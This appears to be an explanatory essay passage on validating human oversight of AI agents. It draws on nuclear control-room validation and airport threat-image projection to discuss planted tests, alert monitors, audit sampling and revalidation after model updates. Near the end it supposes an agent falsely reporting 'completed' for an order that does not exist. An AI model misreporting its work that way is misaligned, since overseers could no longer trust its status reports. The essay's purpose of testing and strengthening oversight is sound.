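The designers set the criteria before the trial and separate pass/fail measures from diagnostic ones. They must resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before the NRC can accept the design. Diagnostic measures, such as workload, help explain what went wrong. Each criterion needs a stated basis, which can be an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing system, the record of many earlier systems, or expert judgement. In the shop, the bank's deadline sets a requirement that the operator stop the wrong payment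 before 15:00. Results with the current alerts could be the benchmark for how many legitimate payments operators may delay.

Few plants can spare enough crews for random assignment to even out differences between crews, so the NRC prefers to balance the scenarios and their order across crews. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues describe such a plan for the Halden alarm experiment in *The Use of Simulation in the Development of Human Factors Guidelines*. They prepared 16 scenarios for 16 trials, so no crew met the same scenario twice.

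Passing a test with only a few operators is also limited evidence that the wording works. If all ten operators in a test stop the incorrect payment, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would succeed about one time in twenty. The NRC asks designers to allow a margin of error because performance may vary more in real work than in the trial.

The method has other gaps. In a paper for NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), O'Hara lists questions that validation teams struggle with, including how much testing is enough, how to set criteria for mental states such as awareness, and what to conclude when measures conflict. O'Hara also notes that validation may need new guidance for future plants, where one crew may run several small reactors. An operator with twenty AI agents already has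 a similar job, since they also oversee several systems at once.

### Fake threats in real baggage

A simulator trial lasts a few hours or days, but airports measure screeners' performance during normal work with threat image projection. This software adds X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the scans of passengers' bags. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button, and the system immediately reports whether the threat was fake. If it was, they inspect the bag again without the added image.

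*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners caught fewer than 90% of the fakes. That is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average.

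Scores on the fake images also predicted how well screeners caught real items. Airport staff recruited people to carry prohibited items through security in 1,184 covert tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake images had almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so someone who finds 90% of planted images will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats. Some fakes look artificial, and screeners may recognise images they have seen before.

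*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of threats that represent what screeners have to find. A company whose operators review refund requests would need a similar library. If every planted request is a $9,999 refund to an overseas account, operators will learn to catch that kind of request and little else.

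The airport's system recorded hits and misses on the fakes but not false alarms, so planted tests also need to be paired with a measure of false alarms. The shop can get one by having a second person review a sample of the legitimate requests that operators denied.

### How often to plant a test

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Airport screeners could work for years without seeing a real bomb, and airports plant fakes in 1% to 4% of bags partly to counter this effect. The tests therefore change the performance they measure. A screener who sees a threat in one of every 35 bags, as at the airport in the study, is more willing to flag a bag than one who never sees any. Operators who see more planted requests may likewise deny more requests, including legitimate ones. A team comparing two versions of an alert therefore has to plant tests equally often in both.

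Planting fewer tests slows the measurement. If the refund shop replaced 2.9% of its better monitor's 59 daily alerts with tests, each operator handling that full load would see fewer than two tests a day. Collecting 100 results from one operator would take about twelve weeks, and collecting 214 would take about half a year. The shop could compare two wordings sooner by pooling results from many operators, but it should take longer to judge any one operator.

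### Mistaking a real threat for a test

If 29 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous ones planted as tests and one is truly harmful, an operator who sees a dangerous request and thinks "this is probably a test" will be right 29 times out of 30. That belief is harmless only if the operator responds to tests and real requests in the same way. The organization should therefore have operators deny and report every dangerous request, and reveal a test only after the operator has responded.

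The message that follows also matters. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who have only seen threats as fake images may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the system reports no fake image, even though whatever looked suspicious is then really in the bag. An operator could make the same mistake after reading "Not a test". A safer message would be "This request is real. The payment is still on hold. Call the fraud team."

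Covert tests help because the threat arrives through the ordinary route. For the refund shop, a colleague could send a fraudulent email about an order set up for the test and see whether the agent, the monitor and the operator stop the payment. Buser and colleagues point out that frequent covert tests also make screeners expect real threats.

Approving a planted request must never trigger the dangerous action it describes. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers, the software changed only the text on the screen, but in live work this would let the operator approve the original request without having read it. The shop should then show the original request, whatever the operator answers, as screeners inspect the bag a second time. It should also warn the fraud team and the bank about the test, so that nobody freezes a real customer's account because of it.

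Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an operator who misses a planted test should get a break, a change of task or retraining. They also call this kind of monitoring workplace surveillance and warn that an employer could use the data for other purposes. If operators' pay depends on the tests, they have a reason to learn what the tests look like instead of reading the requests, and the results can lose their value as a measure.

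### Monitoring after release

After release, the software can record how operators work without planting anything. Mitchell and colleagues propose several warning signs:

- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- Reviews of complicated actions take no longer than reviews of simple ones.
- Operators disagree with the agent less often as time passes.
- Operators no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise.

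Each sign could have a harmless cause. Reviews may get shorter because operators have learned where to look, and disagreement may decline because the agent has improved. Planted requests can help show whether the cause is harmless. If reviews get shorter and operators still catch as many planted requests as before, they have probably become more skilled.

Audits of past decisions can find problems that nobody thought to plant, but they seldom catch rare ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 will contain no harmful requests about 61% of the time. Auditors should therefore also review the largest payments and any that customers later disputed, but use only the random sample to estimate rates.

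Monitoring also covers habituation, which short experiments can't measure. Sessions in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues lasted only about 20 minutes. Attention may decline within a shift as well as over several months. CASRA (2018), a security research centre in Zurich, cites a study in which screeners caught fewer planted images after ten minutes when their workload was high. To measure the slower decline, the shop could randomly assign operators to the old or new wording for eight weeks and compare the first week with the last. If the new wording helps only in the first week, its advantage probably came from its novelty.

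The same record should include the number of agents each operator oversees. An alert that works for an operator with five agents may fail when that operator has twenty, even if its wording hasn't changed.

### When the agent changes

The NRC calls for a new validation when a modification changes operators' tasks or makes them more demanding, but not when it has little effect on workload or the likelihood of error. By that standard, replacing the model behind an agent can call for a new validation even if the interface looks the same.

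Suppose an update to the refund agents cuts the rate of harmful actions from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Even if the better monitor's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, the share of its alerts that are true falls from about 15% to 1.8%. A line such as "about 1 in 7 alerts of this kind is correct" would be wrong from the day the update is released.

An update can also change what an agent reports about itself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting tests for agents as well, such as asking for a summary of a file that someone has deliberately deleted. The refund shop could ask each new version to process an order that doesn't exist. If the agent reports "completed", the shop should fix the false report before it asks operators to rely on the agent's status messages.
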